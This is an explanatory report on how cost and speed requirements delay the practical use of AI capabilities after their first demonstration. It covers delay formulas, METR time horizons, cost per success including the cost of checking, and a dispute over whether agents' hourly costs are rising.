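# How cost and speed requirements delay usable AI capabilities, and how forecasts adjust for them

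## Why a demonstrated capability may not yet be usable

An AI system can perform a task well before it is cheap and fast enough for routine use. The first success may have taken thousands of attempts, or many hours on expensive chips. Forecasts of AI's effects therefore need to distinguish two dates. The *first demonstration* is the date on which an AI system first performs a task, at any cost or speed. The *date of practical use* is the date on which a system first performs the task within the cost and speed that a stated use requires.

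That definition includes the words "a stated use" because the acceptable cost and time vary by use. A mathematician might pay $3,000 and wait a week for a solution to a famous open problem, but nobody would pay that much to correct a typing error on a website. A use's *cost and speed requirement* is the highest cost and longest time per task that are acceptable for that use. One first demonstration can therefore have many dates of practical use, some on the same day as the demonstration and some years later.

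### What it takes to run a model

Developers train a model once, at great expense, and then run it many times. Running a trained model is called *inference*. A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. It writes one token at a time, and each new token requires another round of calculation. Providers charge by the token, usually in dollars per million, so the cost of a task depends on the price per token and on how many tokens the model reads and writes. A short answer may take a few hundred tokens. An agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, can use millions, most of which the user never reads.

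Speed has two measures. *Latency* is the time from a request to the response or action it needs. *Throughput* is the total output of a set of chips per second, over all users. A provider can raise throughput by serving more people at once on the same chips, which makes each token cheaper but slows the output each person receives. Suppose a set of chips serves 200 users at 50 tokens per second each, a throughput of 10,000 tokens per second. A task that needs 3 million tokens generated in sequence would take 60,000 seconds, or nearly 17 hours, and cost $30 at $10 per million tokens. Serving fewer users on the same chips would shorten the wait but raise the price.

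First successes are expensive because a model often does better at a task when given more computation. It can reason at greater length before it answers, or make many separate attempts and keep the best one. A note by METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, treats an agent's score as a function of expenditure, which can stand for money, tokens or time. On some tasks the curve flattens early, while on others it keeps rising even at very high expenditure. The note quotes Kapoor and colleagues (2025) on AlphaCode, a system that DeepMind built for programming contests. AlphaCode's accuracy was close to zero on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. OpenAI has published a similar curve showing how the probability that its model solves the Erdős unit-distance problem, a research problem in geometry, varies with the amount of computation.

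Retrying works best when answers can be checked automatically, as a test suite checks a program. Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept growing as the number of attempts rose ten-thousandfold. Without an automatic checker, though, the usual methods for picking the correct attempt stopped improving after several hundred attempts. A large budget can therefore produce a correct answer that nobody can reliably pick out from the wrong ones.

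The same curve also shows how much an agent must spend to reach a fixed score. If no system can do a task, no finite amount is enough. The amount becomes finite at the first demonstration, but it may be very large, because a laboratory that wants to be first has good reason to spend heavily. Practical use begins when the amount drops below what the application can justify spending. In the invented case above, suppose that the model succeeds about once in a hundred attempts and that a checker can recognise the success. A hundred attempts at $30 each cost $3,000. If the attempts run in parallel, the answer still arrives within 17 hours, but running all hundred one after another takes more than two months.

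### The time horizon, and what it leaves out

To estimate when AI will first complete a task that no AI has yet done, forecasters most often extrapolate METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times independently. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

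The result is an average over uneven performance. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown very fast. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They also reported that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the timing study behind the AI 2027 scenario, cites METR's earlier figures of about seven months per doubling over 2019 to 2025 and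 3.5 months from 2024 onward. The 3.5-month figure came from only a few models, but the faster pace has since held up.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that equals a little over four months of progress. Forecasters who use the trend to date a first demonstration should allow for at least that much error before adding any delay for cost.

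A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 27 hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, though METR publishes no exact times because these vary so much with the provider and the setup. A horizon does not measure cost either. METR runs its agents up to a limit on tokens and time, so each horizon describes what a model can do within that limit, and a different limit can give a different horizon. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, says in a passage quoted in the METR note that it could calculate a horizon only because it capped its agents at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the agents succeeded too often for the method to work.

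METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most paid work and have clearer criteria for success. The people whose times set the human baseline start without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. The horizon trend is based on success half the time, which is a low standard for many uses. A date from the trend is therefore closer to the first demonstration of a capability than to its practical use. Cost and speed account for only part of the gap between the two, and the method described here covers only that part.

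### The basic delay formula

Suppose that the cost of doing a task, to a fixed standard, falls by the same factor every year. If it starts at some level and falls tenfold a year, it stands at a tenth of that level after one year and a hundredth after two. The wait until it reaches the required level is then:

delay in years = log(starting cost / required cost) / log(yearly factor by which cost falls)

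The base of the logarithm makes no difference as long as it is the same above and below the line.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system first performs a task at a cost of $3,000, but the intended use is economical only at $30 or less. The cost has to fall 100-fold. If it falls tenfold a year, the delay is log 100 / log 10 = 2 years. If it falls fivefold a year, the delay is log 100 / log 5, or about 2.9 years.

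Estimates of a long delay are usually more sensitive to errors in the yearly rate of cost decline than to errors in the starting cost. If the first success had cost $6,000, twice the assumed figure, the delay would grow by less than four months at the faster rate and by about five at the slower one. An error in the rate changes the whole delay proportionally. If costs fell threefold per year, the same $3,000 task would take 50 months to reach $30, more than twice as long as if they fell tenfold. Measured rates of decline also vary widely from task to task, so most of the uncertainty in a long delay will usually come from the rate.

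The relevant cost is that of the finished task, which depends only partly on the price of a token. In the $3,000 case, the task took 100 attempts, each using 3 million tokens at $10 per million. Reducing any of these three numbers lowers the cost. If the token price fell fivefold, a newer model needed half as many tokens per attempt, and one attempt in ten succeeded instead of one in a hundred, the cost would fall 100-fold.

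The assumption of a steady yearly factor also looks weakest here, because it requires each new generation of models to cut the cost of reaching every score by the same proportion. METR sees some reason to think that new models make their largest difference at the expensive end, by reaching scores that an earlier model would hardly have reached at any price. McFadyen and colleagues (2026), quoted in the same note, found that the gains from one generation to the next came mainly from "greater task reach and reliability" and less from efficiency. For a task at the edge of what AI can do, the cost therefore probably drops in steps, as a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries gives way to one that succeeds most of the time. A smooth rate taken from token prices could then put the date of practical use too late. The formula is still a reasonable first estimate, and forecasters can look up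 or measure its inputs.

There is often no delay, because the first success already costs no more than the use allows, which makes the logarithm in the numerator zero or negative. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated, by eye from one of METR's charts, that in early 2025 AI agents cost about 30 times less than people on the median METR task, and perhaps 5 to 10 times less on average. If a use requires only that the AI cost no more than a person, a typical task of that kind was affordable as soon as a model could do it. A stricter requirement brings the delay back, as in the AI 2027 forecast, which requires coding agents that are both far cheaper and far faster than human engineers.

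The same formula works for speed, with time per task replacing cost and the yearly gain in speed replacing the yearly fall in cost. Each calculation gives a date, and the later one is the earliest possible date of practical use, but only if a single system can meet both limits at once. The trade-off between throughput and latency may prevent that. In the invented case, a provider that cuts the cost to $30 by serving more users at once on the same chips will lengthen the 17-hour wait.

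The forecaster first states the use and its cost and speed requirement, before looking at what the AI costs. Otherwise, it is easy to choose a requirement that yields the delay one already expected. The forecaster then finds the cost and time of the first success, estimates the rates at which cost falls and speed rises, and uses the formula to calculate the delay. Finally, the forecaster runs the same calculation on older capabilities, whose dates of first success and of becoming usable are both known, to see how far off it would have been.

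## Deciding what cost and speed count as usable

The choice of cost and speed requirement can move the date of practical use by years. Each tenfold cut in the maximum acceptable cost adds one year to the delay if the cost of a task falls tenfold a year, and about 17 months if it falls only fivefold a year.

Suppose that a person does a task for $1,000 and that an AI system first performs it for $10,000. The delay then depends on how much the use can bear:

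| Highest acceptable cost | Delay if cost falls tenfold a year | Delay if cost falls fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (a hundred times the person's price) | none | none |
| $1,000 (the person's price) | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| $100 (a tenth) | 2 years | 2.9 years |
| $33 (a thirtieth) | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| $1 (a thousandth) | 4 years | 5.7 years |

Every row describes the same AI system, so two forecasters who agree completely about the technology could still publish dates four years apart.

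*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) is a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In the comments, a reader who assumed that prices fall 90% a year imagined a world in which AI could do all of a company's coding in 2031 but cost too much to deploy until 2035. One of the forecasters replied that their coding milestone includes an efficiency limit, so the reader's world would reach it in 2035 and have only "a very expensive replication" of the same abilities in 2031. The two were describing the same events. At the reader's rate of decline, a four-year wait implies that the 2031 system costs 10,000 times more than the company can justify.

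### Requirements in published forecasts

Some published forecasts set no limit on cost, while others require a cost hundreds of times below a human wage. The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), includes both kinds of question. In autumn 2023, the survey asked 2,778 researchers, among other things, when each of 39 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not it would choose to. That standard doesn't limit what the system costs to run, so the answers are close to forecasts of a first demonstration.

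*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, in which 421 people predicted the scores that AI would reach on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. One benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR built. Under the survey's *human-cost-parity rule*, a score counts only if the AI's computation cost no more than the wages of a person doing the same task to the same level.

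Applying the rule to a test with many questions takes some care, because people and AI systems may solve different ones. Lifland and Jurkovic reproduce a procedure for doing this. The forecaster estimates what each question would cost people to solve, including any extra cost of getting a solution where people fail, and ranks the questions by that cost. If the AI solved 60% of the test, the forecaster adds up the human costs of the cheapest 60% of questions. For each question the AI did not solve, the forecaster then adds the cost of the most expensive question in that group.

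Suppose a test has five questions that would cost people $100, $200, $400, $1,000 and $3,000 to answer, and the AI solves three. The cheapest three come to $700, and the two unsolved ones add $400 each, so the AI may spend up to $1,500 on the whole test. This limit is the same even if the AI solved the $3,000 question. The procedure is therefore strict for an AI that does best on questions that are expensive for people to answer.

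On RE-Bench, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly met the rule. It made 128 separate half-hour attempts at each task, and an automatic scorer picked the best. It scored 0.61 for an estimated $1,300, while the median person scored 0.66 in eight hours for an estimated $1,500. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems on which earlier models had managed 2%. Binksmith and colleagues listed that score as unconfirmed because they were unsure whether its cost was within the limit.

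Grace and colleagues set a somewhat stricter limit for their broadest milestone, *high-level machine intelligence*, which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The wording goes back to the survey's 2016 edition, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that cost was included because society would change profoundly if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively. An older questionnaire, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), had no cost limit and required only a machine that could do most professions "at least as well as a typical human".

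Subtracting a year or two from 2047 would not give a sound forecast without the cost limit, because answers varied enough with how the question was asked to hide any effect of the limit. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The cost limit was the same, yet the 50% date was 2116. The researchers do not know why the two dates differ by almost 70 years, though they suggest that some respondents may have been thinking of adoption despite the instruction. Even for high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents named a year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year.

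The AI Futures Project sets its cost limit as a share of a company's computing power, or *compute*. Its *Automated Coder* is an AI that can replace all the human coders at a leading AI company. With the AI and no human coders, the company must be able to work as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI, while using no more than 5% of its compute to run the AI. If a company spends $10 billion a year on compute and employs 1,000 coders, the limit is $500 million a year, or $500,000 for each coder replaced, which could be more or less than the coder's pay. The limit also rises as the company buys more compute, even if the AI doesn't change.

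The *superhuman coder*, the earlier milestone from AI 2027, is much stricter. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, the company must be able to run 30 agents for every human research engineer it has, again on 5% of its compute. Each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. These tasks include programming experiments but not deciding which ones to run. If the invented company's 1,000 coders are all research engineers, the same $500 million must pay for 30,000 agents, each doing the work of 30 top engineers. That leaves about $560 for a year of one engineer's work, about 1/900 of what the Automated Coder is allowed.

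If costs fall tenfold a year, meeting a requirement 900 times tighter takes almost three years. The AI 2027 forecasters' median estimates for getting from human cost and speed to the superhuman coder's requirement were shorter, between 6 and 13.5 months, partly because they expected costs to fall faster. Lifland and Jurkovic chose the 5% limit because they project that AI companies will be spending about that share of their compute on automating research when the milestone arrives. A company willing to spend half its compute would have a limit ten times looser and, if costs fell tenfold a year, could meet it a year sooner.

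Milestones that cover the whole economy also raise the question of how much work the AI must be able to do at once. The AI Futures Project's *Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI* must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but not all at the same time. It has to be able to do any 10% of those jobs using half of the country's AI compute. Anthropic describes "powerful AI", which some call artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a system that can run as millions of copies on the hardware that trained it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this to mean that the AI could automate most remote office jobs, though there might not be enough compute to automate all of them at once. On that reading, a system could qualify as powerful AI while people still do much of the work it is able to do.

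### Which uses can bear a high cost

A very high cost can be acceptable when one success is enough. Once someone has proved a theorem, anyone can read the proof for free, so the cost of finding it has to be paid only once. The same is true of a new drug candidate, or of a flaw in a widely used program that lets an attacker into thousands of computers. The limit is what the result is worth to whoever pays for it. If a successful attack would bring in $5 million and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of working, spending up to $500,000 per attempt could make sense.

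Few buyers will pay more for an AI's work than a person would charge for the same result. A cost limit far above a human wage applies mainly where people cannot do the work, refuse to do it or would take too long. A criminal who cannot recruit skilled hackers might pay ten times a hacker's wage for an AI to do the work, while a bank that already employs a security team would not.

For routine work that people already do, an AI is usable only if it costs no more than their wages. The evidence on how much of this work AI can do at that cost is mixed. Fortune (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that his team's compute cost far more than its employees. But his team does deep-learning research, which uses a lot of compute for experiments that no employee could do by hand, so the comparison shows little about replacing staff. The same article cites a 2024 MIT study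 that found automation economically viable in only 23% of jobs that depend heavily on vision.

Software looks very different. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes an early METR result that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a human engineer would have charged. That figure excludes the cost of failed runs, but it is consistent with Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate that AI was already far cheaper than people on the typical METR task.

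Some uses need a cost far below a human wage, usually because the volume is so large that nobody would pay people to do the work. Suppose a careful human check of one email for fraud costs $1. A company that receives ten million emails a day will not spend $10 million a day on checking them, but it might spend $10,000, or a tenth of a cent per email. An AI that matched the human price would still be a thousand times too expensive, and closing that gap would take three more years if the price fell tenfold each year. The superhuman coder in AI 2027 also needs to cost far less than a wage, because it is meant to speed up AI research dramatically, and that requires far more coding than a company could hire people to do.

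People who forecast danger often have good reason to watch for the first expensive success. A government that wants to break into a rival's power grid may need to succeed only once, and it can spend millions of dollars on the attempt. If defenders wait until the same attack costs $1,000, they may prepare years too late. A single expensive success means very little for jobs, because an employer has to pay for the work every day. Employment depends on when the AI becomes cheaper than the people it would replace, and on everything else that slows adoption.

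Some dangers also depend on low cost, so the division is not clean. Fraud by personalised phone call becomes a mass problem only when each call costs very little. A forecaster of misuse may therefore need one date for a state with $10 million to spend on an attack and another for a lone criminal with $1,000. These budgets differ 10,000-fold, so if costs fall tenfold each year, the two dates can be up to four years apart.

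### Common faults in stating the requirement

Summaries of forecasts tend to leave out cost limits. Grace and colleagues asked respondents when AI would be both better and cheaper, but their abstract gives 2047 as the date for machines "outperforming humans in every possible task", without mentioning cost. The AI Futures Project repeats that shorter wording in its account of other forecasts. Someone who reads only the short version will take 2047 as the date when AI becomes good enough, regardless of cost.

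The Automated Coder milestone has lost its limit in the same way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is easier to picture than the original definition, but it leaves out the 5% limit on compute. A company that gave half its compute to coding agents might meet the shorter definition well before it met the original.

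Stating a cost without a speed is just as common. Neither the human-cost-parity rule nor the definition of high-level machine intelligence sets a time limit. Claude's 128 half-hour attempts at each RE-Bench task would take 64 hours if run one after another, or half an hour if all run at once, compared with eight hours for the person. The cost rule treats these cases alike, though the difference would matter a great deal to somebody waiting for the answer, and a driverless car that takes too long to brake is useless at any price. Lifland and Jurkovic avoid the problem by requiring human speed as well as human cost at each of their intermediate milestones, and only then requiring a 30-fold improvement.

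A speed requirement should also specify what has to be faster. The superhuman coder has to *finish* tasks 30 times sooner. Anthropic's powerful AI has to take in information and act 10 to 100 times faster than a person, but it may still have to wait for slow software or the physical world. Suppose a job takes an engineer ten hours, including one hour waiting for a program to run. An AI that works 100 times faster but has to wait for the same program finishes in about 65 minutes. That makes it only about nine times faster on the whole job, well short of the 30 times required of a superhuman coder.

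Forecasters also go wrong when they take the quality standard from one person and the cost from another. On RE-Bench, the median eight-hour attempt by a person scored 0.66 for about $1,500, while the best of eight such attempts scored 1.27 for about $10,000. Requiring a score of 1.27 for $1,500 combines the best result with the typical cost, which is nearly seven times stricter than what people achieved. If costs fall tenfold a year, that mistake adds ten months to the forecast. The right human cost for top work is also uncertain. Binksmith and colleagues point out that hiring one very skilled person might be cheaper than paying for eight attempts, and the 90th-percentile attempt scored 1.22 in a single session.

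The choice of hourly wage usually matters less. One of the METR papers that Milkweed quotes prices human work at $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer. Another reports paying experts about $1,855 on average, or roughly $232 an hour if that covers an eight-hour session. If AI costs fall tenfold a year, switching between these rates moves the date a capability counts as usable by only about two and a half months.

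## Measuring what a capability costs when it first appears

After stating the requirement, the forecaster needs the starting cost. Estimates of that cost can differ a hundredfold even when they draw on the same tests. Using METR's data, one analysis put the cost of having AI do an hour's worth of skilled human work as high as $350, while another put it at a few dollars.

The figure also depends on what it includes. The bill for a single successful run leaves out failed runs. It often also omits the largest cost, which may be a person's time to check the result or the experiments the work required.

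### Reading cost from the curve of score against spending

In its note on score and spending, METR plots one curve for the agent and another for people. The figures below are an invented example of such a pair of curves for one task, scored out of 100.

| Score to reach | Agent's cost | Person's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $20 | $200 | 0.1 |
| 80 | $200 | $400 | 0.5 |
| 90 | $5,000 | $600 | 8.3 |

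Most published test results give the *score at fixed spending*. If a tester stops the agent and the person at $200 each, the agent scores 80 and the person 60, so the agent looks clearly better. Forecasting practical use requires the *spending at fixed score*, such as the $5,000 the agent needs to reach 90. The *cost ratio* is the agent's cost divided by the person's cost for the same score. METR's note gives the inverse, called *human-relative cost*, so a cost ratio of 0.1 appears there as 10.

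The ratio of this agent's cost to a person's varies with the score. It would be constant only if their curves of score against cost differed by a constant factor in cost. METR thinks that on most tasks today the agent's curve flattens sooner than the person's, which makes agents cheaper for a modest result and more expensive for an excellent one. A newly demonstrated ability usually lies near the top of the agent's curve, so a ratio taken from easier work may greatly understate its cost.

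The curves are hard to measure. An agent that expects a week's budget may plan differently from one that expects a day's, so its results after the first day can understate what it would achieve with only a day's budget. When the score is a chance of success, going from 95% to 100% may also matter far more than going from 40% to 45%, even though both are gains of five percentage points.

### Cost per success

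For tasks with a right answer, the simplest measure of starting cost comes from Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*:

cost per success = cost of one attempt / chance that an attempt succeeds

If an attempt costs $6 and succeeds 30% of the time, a success costs $20 on average, because it takes an average of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, attempts to get one.

Erol and colleagues applied the measure to questions with known answers, from two-digit sums to contest mathematics. The model with the cheapest tokens often did not give the cheapest correct answers. On two-digit sums, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. But o1 was cheaper on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for American school students. With a human expert doing whatever the model could not do more cheaply, each problem cost $15.33 using the small model and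 $2.85 using o1. Asking a model the same question three or four times and taking the majority answer can raise the score, but it never lowered the cost of a correct answer in these tests.

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, so applying it to an average over many tasks is misleading. Suppose a model always solves three of ten tasks and never solves the other seven. At $6 an attempt, the three tasks cost $6 each, and retrying never solves the rest. But the average success rate is 30%, so the formula gives $20 per success for every task. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon partly followed this pattern, so forecasters should estimate the success rate for each task separately.

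The cost per success is hard to estimate from a first demonstration, which often includes only one success. In the invented case from the start of this report, one of a hundred $30 attempts succeeded, for an estimated cost of $3,000 per success. But the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.025% to 5.4%, so the true cost per success could be as low as $550 or as high as $120,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, that range makes the length of the delay uncertain by more than two years. Laboratories also announce lucky successes more readily than unlucky failures, so the true cost is more likely to be above the estimate than below it.

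More attempts narrow the range. Ten successes in a thousand attempts would put the cost per success between about $1,600 and $6,300, and forecasts based on those two figures would differ by seven months. However, the test would cost $30,000.

### Adding the cost of checking

Someone has to find out which attempts succeeded. If a program can do that, the cost may be negligible. If a person has to do it, every attempt needs a check, including the ones that fail:

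cost per success = (cost of one attempt + cost of one check) / chance of success

If an attempt costs $6, checking it costs $40, and 30% of attempts succeed, each success costs $46 / 0.3, or about $153. The check raises the cost almost eightfold. Even if tokens were free, a success would still cost $40 / 0.3, or about $133. Doubling the success rate to 60% would lower the cost much more, to about $77.

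The basic delay formula can be badly wrong if the forecaster applies it to the whole $153. Suppose the use is viable only at $140 or less, and token costs fall tenfold a year. The formula then gives a delay of about two weeks. But only the $6 token cost is falling, and it has to drop to $2 before the total reaches $140, which takes almost six months. If the limit is $130, cheaper tokens alone will never be enough.

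*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of checking a model's office work. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own jobs. Across 220 tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, worth $361 at typical wages, and 109 minutes to check a model's version, worth $86.

Experts preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's 39% of the time. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert per attempt, which implies a cost of less than a dollar. Once Patwardhan and colleagues included the cost of checks and retries, it was only 1.63 times cheaper. Checking made up about 99% of GPT-5's cost per success, so making its tokens free would have saved almost nothing. The older GPT-4o was more than 5,000 times cheaper than the expert per attempt, but experts preferred its work so rarely that relying on it would have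 cost nearly twice as much as the expert.

These figures probably overstate the cost of using AI for such work. They count an attempt as a success only if it beats the expert's version, yet experts most often rated GPT-5's losing attempts "acceptable but subpar". A second check of the same job would probably take less time than the first, and people's work often needs checking too. However, the calculation leaves out the damage from serious mistakes, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic.

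Buyers can also use cost per success to decide whether to try the AI at all. A buyer who tries it once, and hires a person if it fails, always pays for the attempt and the check, and also pays the person in the 70% of cases where the AI fails. On average, this saves money compared with hiring the person from the start if, and only if, the person charges more than the cost per success, which is $153 in the example.

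The cost per success depends on what counts as success. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming fixes. If half the apparent successes are unusable, the true cost per success is twice the measured cost.

### The dispute over hourly cost

The time horizons that METR measures have grown quickly, but so has the amount of computation that agents use. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. A rising cost per task does not show this by itself, because an agent that does tasks three times as long at three times the cost is no more expensive relative to a person. Ord therefore used an agent's *hourly cost*, which is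 the cost of doing a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the hours that a person would need for it.

METR could not simply supply this figure because it lets agents run until their scores stop improving, and sometimes far longer, so it can spend much more than the result required. Ord instead used a chart on METR's GPT-5 page that shows the time horizon each model reaches at each budget per task. On that chart, a human software engineer costs at best about $120 an hour.

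At their cheapest, the AI models cost much less, from $0.40 an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. Each model's hourly cost rose steeply as tasks approached the longest it could manage. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks.

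Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use will lag behind the time horizon trend "by increasingly large amounts". If so, forecasters could not adjust for the delay by adding a fixed number of months to the trend, because the delay would keep growing.

Ord acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an expensive earlier model. Ord thought the true costs of the OpenAI models might be several times lower, which is important because those models supply most of the high figures.

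Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* raises a different objection. Ord analysed only models that were among the best available at their release, which leaves out how much cheaper the same ability becomes afterwards. But Ord also expected costs to fall eventually, so the objection is about how long that takes, and the starting cost could still be as high as Ord estimated.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees with Ord about the starting cost itself. A longer reply to Ord, published on the same blog in 2026, tests the question on METR's records of individual runs. Its author estimated each run's cost from its token count and the model's price, then divided by what a person would cost for the same task. For each model, the author looked at solved tasks whose length was close to the model's 50% horizon. The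 newest models solved such tasks for about 3% of the human cost, or less than $4 an hour at Ord's human rate. The ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

The two analyses differ mainly in what they divide. Ord divides the budget per task at which a model reaches a given horizon by the length of that horizon. METR fits each horizon to tasks of every length, so success on a four-hour task raises the horizon even if the horizon is only 1.6 hours. Because the chart counts any unfinished run as a failure, the budget has to be large enough for those long tasks, yet Ord divides it by the much shorter horizon.

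Suppose a model solves every kind of task for $5 per hour of human work, so that a four-hour task costs $20. If its horizon reaches 1.6 hours only once the budget covers four-hour tasks, Ord's method divides $20 by 1.6 and gives $12.50 an hour, two and a half times the true cost. The error grows if some successful runs cost much more than usual, because the budget must cover those too. In METR's records, GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range required a budget of more than $10 per task. Across all the models in the reply, the method overstated the median hourly cost by between 9 and 64 times. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also create a false trend.

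The reply then examines whether a spending limit would slow progress. It defines an *affordable time horizon* as the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a stated share of the human cost. This chance is the model's chance of success multiplied by the chance that a success costs no more than the limit. If a model solves 70% of two-hour tasks and 80% of those successes are within the limit, it completes 56% of the tasks affordably, so two hours is within its affordable horizon.

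When spending was limited to between 1/4 and 1/32 of the human cost, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months from 2024 onward, about as fast as the horizon without a limit. The stricter limits excluded some models, but enough recent ones stayed within them to sustain this growth rate. This contradicts the growing lag that Ord describes. For example, if a limit halves the horizon at every date and the horizon doubles every three months, the delay is always three months.

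The reply has weaknesses too. Its main results use only successful runs, and models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failures made little difference for most models but raised the cost of o1 and o3. The cost figures are also estimates. METR's records often give only the total number of tokens, so the author assumed that agents read and write equal amounts. The prices came from a reseller that listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's rate. METR ran the models with different agent software, which affects how many tokens they use. These problems could easily shift the 3% figure, but they could hide a strong upward trend only if they distorted costs several-fold and the distortion changed with the horizon.

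The reply therefore gives the better estimate of what an agent usually spends on software tasks it can do. Ord's figures are closer to what a user must be ready to pay per task to get everything the model can do, including its rare and expensive successes. That amount may be the relevant one for a first demonstration at the limit of a model's ability. The reply's evidence also does not extend to the 27-hour horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measured on harder tasks in November 2026.

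A forecaster still needs to turn the 3% into a cost per success. At the 50% horizon, half the attempts fail, so the ratio becomes about 6% if failures cost as much as successes. This calculation is enough when tests can check the work automatically, as they do for most of METR's tasks. If a person must check each attempt, and checking costs about 24% of the job, as in GDPval, the ratio becomes (3% + 24%) / 0.5, or 54%. This estimate is rough because it combines two very different sets of tasks, but it suggests that for work without an automatic check, the person's time will often matter much more than the dispute over token costs.

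### Abilities that a fixed budget hides

A test that stops agents early can miss an ability while it is still expensive. The ability would then show up only once it was fairly cheap, and the forecaster would date its first demonstration too late. Adding a delay for cost would count part of that wait twice.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how much agents' performance on cybersecurity tasks can depend on their token budget. AISI gave agents narrow hacking exercises in which they had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Around 8% of the exercises were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20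 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Abilities that the lower token limit hides may still be affordable. At $10 per million tokens, the lower limit allows $25 of spending per task and the higher limit allows $500. Fourteen hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour would cost $2,100. An evaluator who used only the lower limit would therefore miss an ability that already costs less than hiring a person.

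AISI had earlier found that horizons on these exercises doubled every 4.7 months under the lower limit of 2.5 million tokens. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, which is a rough estimate of how long it takes to go from agents that need 50 million tokens for 14-hour hacking tasks to agents that need only 2.5 million.

Over the past year, the trend in these horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The gap between what is possible and what is cheap therefore appears to widen, but this does not necessarily support Ord, because a fixed token limit becomes stricter as tasks get longer, even if agents are not becoming more expensive relative to people. AISI found that a task that would take a person ten times longer needs between five and ten times as many tokens. At that rate, the ratio of agent cost to human cost would stay level or fall slightly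 as tasks grew longer, so a limit set as a share of human cost, like those in the reply to Ord, would not become stricter over time.
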